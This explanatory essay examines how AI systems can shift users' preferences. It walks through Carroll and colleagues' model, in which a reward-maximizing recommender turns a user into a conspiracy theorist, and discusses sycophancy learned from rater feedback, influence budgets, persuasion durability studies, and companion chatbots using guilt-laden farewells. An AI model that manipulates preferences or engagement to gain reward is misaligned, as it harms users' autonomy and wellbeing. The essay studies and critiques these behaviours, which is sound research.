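Someone who has grown attached to a chatbot can delete it at any time. If a few months without it would bring back her old habits and wishes, the change seems easy to reverse, unlike becoming a parent. But the change itself may be why she doesn't want to delete it.

By the definitions used so far, her change is permanent but not irreversible, like a removable scar that its owner keeps. That seems right for scars, since having one has little effect on what a person thinks about removing it. A change in preferences is different, because the person who changed usually has to decide to undo it, and she decides with her new preferences. A patient whose brain stimulator makes her reckless is in a similar position, but her doctor can switch off the current and ask her again, while most people who use a chatbot or a video site have nobody who can do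 the same for them.

AI systems could cause such changes without anyone intending them. A system trained to satisfy people can score well by meeting their existing preferences, but also by shifting those preferences toward things it can easily provide.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

AI researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function that scores each step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the single reward function with a family of them. They call the result a dynamic reward MDP:

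$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

$S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a "cognitive state" of the person, which includes anything about her that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs or mood. $R_\theta$ gives the scores she would assign in that state. The transition rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the world's next state and the person's next cognitive state, so an action can change both.

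In their simplest example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown this material at −100, even for a future in which he has become a conspiracy theorist. Once influenced, he scores it at +100, even for a future in which he has stopped being one.

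Suppose each step counts as Bob would score it at the time, and doing nothing scores 0. Showing him conspiracy theories at every one of $H$ steps then earns

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

The system breaks even after two steps, is 100 ahead after three, and is 2,800 ahead after thirty. Any system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because it loses reward only once, when he objects, and gains reward at every later step, when he approves.

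Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can change from one reward function to another but can't change back. If her long-run average score is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. They think recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to this case, since each click records what the user wants at that moment.

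The example also shows why measures of reachability can't solve the problem. Bob returns to his natural state after one step of inaction, so neither state ever becomes unreachable. With no discount for time, the relative-reachability penalty is therefore zero. The system could bring him back at any time, but it would lose reward by doing so, and influenced Bob would object.

The system gains nothing from influencing Bob over one or two steps, so an obvious remedy is to make it plan less far ahead. But this creates other problems. Clickbait gets a user's attention now and leaves her disillusioned with the site later. A system that looks only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, because it would have to look further ahead to take account of the later loss.

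### Whose evaluation should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system. The table applies them to Bob.

| Objective | Who scores each step | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | The AI influences him | It pays to move him into whichever state gives high scores |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | The AI influences him, even if there is only one step | His earlier objections count for nothing |
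| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | He stays as he started | It can lock in preferences he would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been by then without the AI | The AI leaves him alone | The AI can't help him develop better than he would have alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step, but the AI may not alter how his preferences develop | The AI leaves him alone | It may permit little besides inaction |
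| Myopic reward | Bob as he is now, looking one step ahead | He stays as he started | It makes the system less capable and still permits clickbait |
| Privileged reward | The version of Bob that the designer considers right | It depends on the version | Someone has to justify the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob, each with a veto | The AI leaves him alone | Often only inaction survives every veto |

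Final reward resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots in which people compare finished answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If flattery or a confident tone makes raters like an answer more, the model learns to use it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear.

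A system that uses the person's original preferences can also change them for the worse, although this approach seems safer. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now scores every step at −10. The natural-shifts objective gives the same result, because without the AI he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

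ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows a policy $\pi$ only if every version of the person expects to do at least as well under it as under inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that nobody could improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This protects Bob, but it would also let someone in his worst state block his own recovery. Suppose Charlie endorses his unhealthy thought patterns and would rather have no therapy than therapy that challenges them. A therapy chatbot could then never challenge them, however grateful he would be later.

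Carroll and colleagues show that no other objective based on the scores alone would solve the problem either. In their example, a woman called Diana doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise when she is tired. When she has energy, she wants it to nudge her, even on tired days. Diana's case has exactly the same states, actions and scores as Bob's. Yet many people who would object to what happens to Bob would think the trainer is helping Diana, though some would call it paternalistic. An objective based only on the scores has to treat both cases alike.

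The model leaves out what distinguishes the two cases, such as the fact that conspiracy theories tend to be false. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model is incomplete, but they doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant. As with becoming a parent, it matters how the new preferences arose as well as which ones the person ends up with.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the assumption that AI systems will inevitably change people's preferences, so that the sensible thing is to limit how much. They call one of their limits bounded influence. It compares the preferences a person is expected to have under the AI's policy $\pi$ with those she would be expected to have under a reference policy $\pi_0$:

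$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here $d$ is some measure of distance between preferences. The AI has to stay within a total budget $B$ over the whole period and within a cap $\delta_{\max}$ at every step:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for all } t$$

This improves on ParetoUD in one respect, since it allows some influence without requiring every version of the person to approve. But neither limit depends on whether the change will last. Suppose we can place a preference on a scale from 0 to 1. App A permanently shifts its user's preference by 0.05. App B shifts its user's preference by 0.5 in the first month, but that shift then halves every month.

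| | Largest gap | Total after 12 months | Total after 36 months | Does the gap close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.80 | No |
| App B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |

With a cap of 0.1, app B fails in its first month, although its effect has almost disappeared a year later. App A stays under the cap, and over one year it also stays within a budget of 1.2. It exceeds that budget only if the counting continues for more than two years. A small permanent shift can therefore pass while a large temporary one fails. To protect reversibility, a designer would have to add another condition, such as requiring the gap to fall below some level within six months of a user's leaving.

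The formula itself also has two problems. Kanwal and Tran want the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but $\Delta(t)$ is the size of the gap at time $t$, so the system can still move someone the whole permitted distance in one step. Because the formula compares expected preferences, it can also miss large effects that cancel out. If a system is equally likely to push someone to either political extreme, her expected position may not change, and the measured influence is then zero.

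The most important choice is the reference policy, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They suggest minimal intervention in some contexts and a human tutor in education. These references give very different results. A good tutor can make a bored pupil enthusiastic, but an AI tutor that did the same would use up its budget if the reference were no teaching. Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that a no-intervention reference is inadequate when a person's preferences are already becoming harmful, as in addiction. The budget measures distance from the reference regardless of direction, so a program that helped a smoker quit could use as much of it as one that got a non-smoker to start.

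If companies choose the reference, they have an incentive to choose one that makes their product look harmless. For example, a company could compare each new version only with the last. Ten updates that each shift users by 0.05 could then shift them by 0.5 in total without any update exceeding a cap of 0.1. Letting users choose their own reference before they start seems fairer, but someone who chose at 16 might not want the same limits at 25, and holding her to them would repeat the fault of the initial-reward objective.

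Kanwal and Tran propose other constraints that would provide some of the missing protection. One is that a system shouldn't increase the factual errors on which a person's preferences depend, which would probably have protected Bob. Another is that the person should endorse the result afterwards. But they judge this endorsement by the person's preferences at the end of the period, which the system has helped to form, so this constraint has the same weakness as final reward.

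### How much people change without AI

People's answers also change when no AI is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as how many children depended on the patient and how many years of life a transplant would add. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of them came up twice in every session, in a different layout each time so that people wouldn't recognise them.

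The 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks changed their answer to the same question about 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the question. The study lasted no more than two weeks. People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were more evenly divided.

Some of this is noise, but probably not all of it. Some participants relied on fewer features as the study went on, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them, or because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that a record of choices can't show which. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least consistent people than for the 147 most consistent.

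People's answers vary from one time to the next, so a different answer after a week with a chatbot is weak evidence that the chatbot changed someone's mind. Researchers need a comparison group to detect influence, and even then they can usually detect it only on average, not in a particular person. Ordinary variation also limits how exact a return to old preferences can be, so it makes sense to allow a margin for it, as with the climate. Someone has their old preferences back if their answers differ from their earlier ones no more than they would have without the chatbot.

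### What remains after the conversation

The best evidence on how long AI's influence lasts comes from research on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK rate their agreement with a political position, discuss it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated the positions once more. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale, so about 14% of it remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero.

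In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised far more than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect kept fading at that rate, practically nothing would be left after ten months, rather than the 14% found in the other study. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the effect disappears quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

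That small part doesn't have to rest on good evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and that participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

Other effects may last longer than changes in political opinions. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that, in a study of 400 people, a conversation with an AI increased intellectual humility, roughly the readiness to admit that one might be wrong. The effect was as large two weeks later as it was immediately afterwards. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a sustained reduction in distress after a single chatbot session, with the main measurement taken a week later. Most people would be glad to keep both effects, so persistence alone is no reason for concern.

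Many persuasion studies have no follow-up. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), for example, measured opinions only right after the conversation and lists this among its limitations.

Persuasion experiments usually involve one conversation, whereas people may talk to a companion chatbot every day. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to everyday use. They made a language model act warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal, by adjusting its internal activity. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

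At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Yet by the end of the month, those who had talked to a warm version were 5.8 points more inclined than the others to seek AI companionship in future. About 23% of all participants showed a pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less. The warm versions had no measurable benefit for participants' emotional or social health.

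In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had just one conversation, and a month later the AI's warmth had no detectable effect on their wish for AI companionship. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but the researchers last measured the daily users at the end of the four weeks, so the trial can't show whether those users' stronger wish for companionship fades once the conversations stop.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did follow up with participants after they had spent three weeks using Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Four weeks later, the researchers measured how much they had continued the activity. This is useful to measure, but someone may stop using a chatbot and still miss it.

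Reliance on AI for thinking is even less well understood. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading-comprehension questions, about half of them with AI help. Everyone answered the last three questions without AI. The people who had been helped solved 76% of these, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped more questions. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm. Its participants answered questions about a work task they had just completed, and less educated people who had used AI for the task did slightly better. Both experiments tested people right after the help ended, so they can't show whether anyone's abilities would have recovered, or declined further, a month later.

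### Stopping and recovering

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers decided when the exposure ended. The results therefore measure how far people recover once the AI is gone, but provide very little evidence about whether those people would have given it up themselves.

A simple model separates the two. Suppose someone uses a system that has changed her preferences. Each month she stops using it with probability $q$. Once she has stopped, she regains her old preference with probability $r$ each month. The average wait for an event with monthly probability $q$ is $1/q$ months, so the expected time until she has her old preference back is

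$$\frac{1}{q} + \frac{1}{r}$$

If both probabilities are 0.5, she is back after 4 months on average. Suppose the system also makes her want to keep using it, so that $q$ falls to 0.01. The expected time rises to 102 months, or eight and a half years, although she would recover just as fast as before if she stopped. She has only about an 11% chance of stopping within a year.

An experiment that took the system away would find recovery within about two months in both cases, and its designers might conclude that the change was easy to reverse. That conclusion would be right about her ability to recover but misleading about what will happen to her. A definition of irreversible change therefore has to count willingness to reverse the change as well as ability. One way is to treat her decision to stop as one of the means of reversal. A change that makes that decision much less likely, unlike a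 scar, damages one of the means of undoing it.

In this model, raising $r$ from 0.5 to 1, so that she recovers in the first month after stopping, cuts the expected time only from 102 months to 101. Raising $q$ from 0.01 to 0.05 instead cuts it to 22. In such a case, a monthly reminder that made it easier to quit might therefore help much more than better support for people who have already quit.

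Relapses add more time when $q$ is low. Suppose that each month after stopping, she regains her old preference with probability 0.5 and starts using the system again with probability 0.25. With $q$ at 0.5, the possibility of relapse raises the expected time to regain her old preference from 4 months to 5. With $q$ at 0.01, it raises it from 102 months to 152, because after each relapse she is likely to take a long time to stop again.

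A company can also lower $q$ without changing what anyone prefers. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,160 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 5 or 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot gave some a neutral farewell and others a reply that played on their fear of missing out. If such replies work, they keep people chatting after they have decided to leave.

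A change can be good even if the person is unwilling to go back. Someone who learned Spanish from an AI tutor won't want to forget it, and most parents don't want their old lives back. A low $q$ makes a change harder to reverse but doesn't make it harmful. For the woman with the chatbot, it matters whether she stays because the conversations are good for her or because she has come to want them more and enjoy them less, as nearly a quarter of the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial did.

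### What developers ask of their systems

AI companies have published rules on how their models may influence people. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to manipulate people or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in their interest. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids steering users to serve the models' own agenda. It also tells models to support users' ties with other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional dependence.

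Anthropic wants Claude to consider how reversible a harm would be, and to take special care before destructive actions when it works on its own. OpenAI asks its models to limit side effects and to prefer steps that are easy to reverse. This advice fits deleting files or sending payments better than it fits a gradual change in what someone wants, because a gradual change has no single destructive step at which a model could stop and ask.

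Anthropic's test of endorsement on reflection is sensible, but its result depends on when the person reflects. After a year of daily conversations with an AI, those conversations may have partly shaped a user's reflection. It would be better to ask her after a break. Breaks have worked for social media. Kanwal and Tran describe a randomised study in which people lost access to Facebook for a time before the 2018 US election. The participants who lost access followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being.

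A developer could do the same with a chatbot by paying a random half of a group of regular users to stop for two months. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the change fades, which bears on $r$. Asking those who stopped, at the end of the two months, whether they want to start again would show whether they still endorse their earlier unwillingness to leave.
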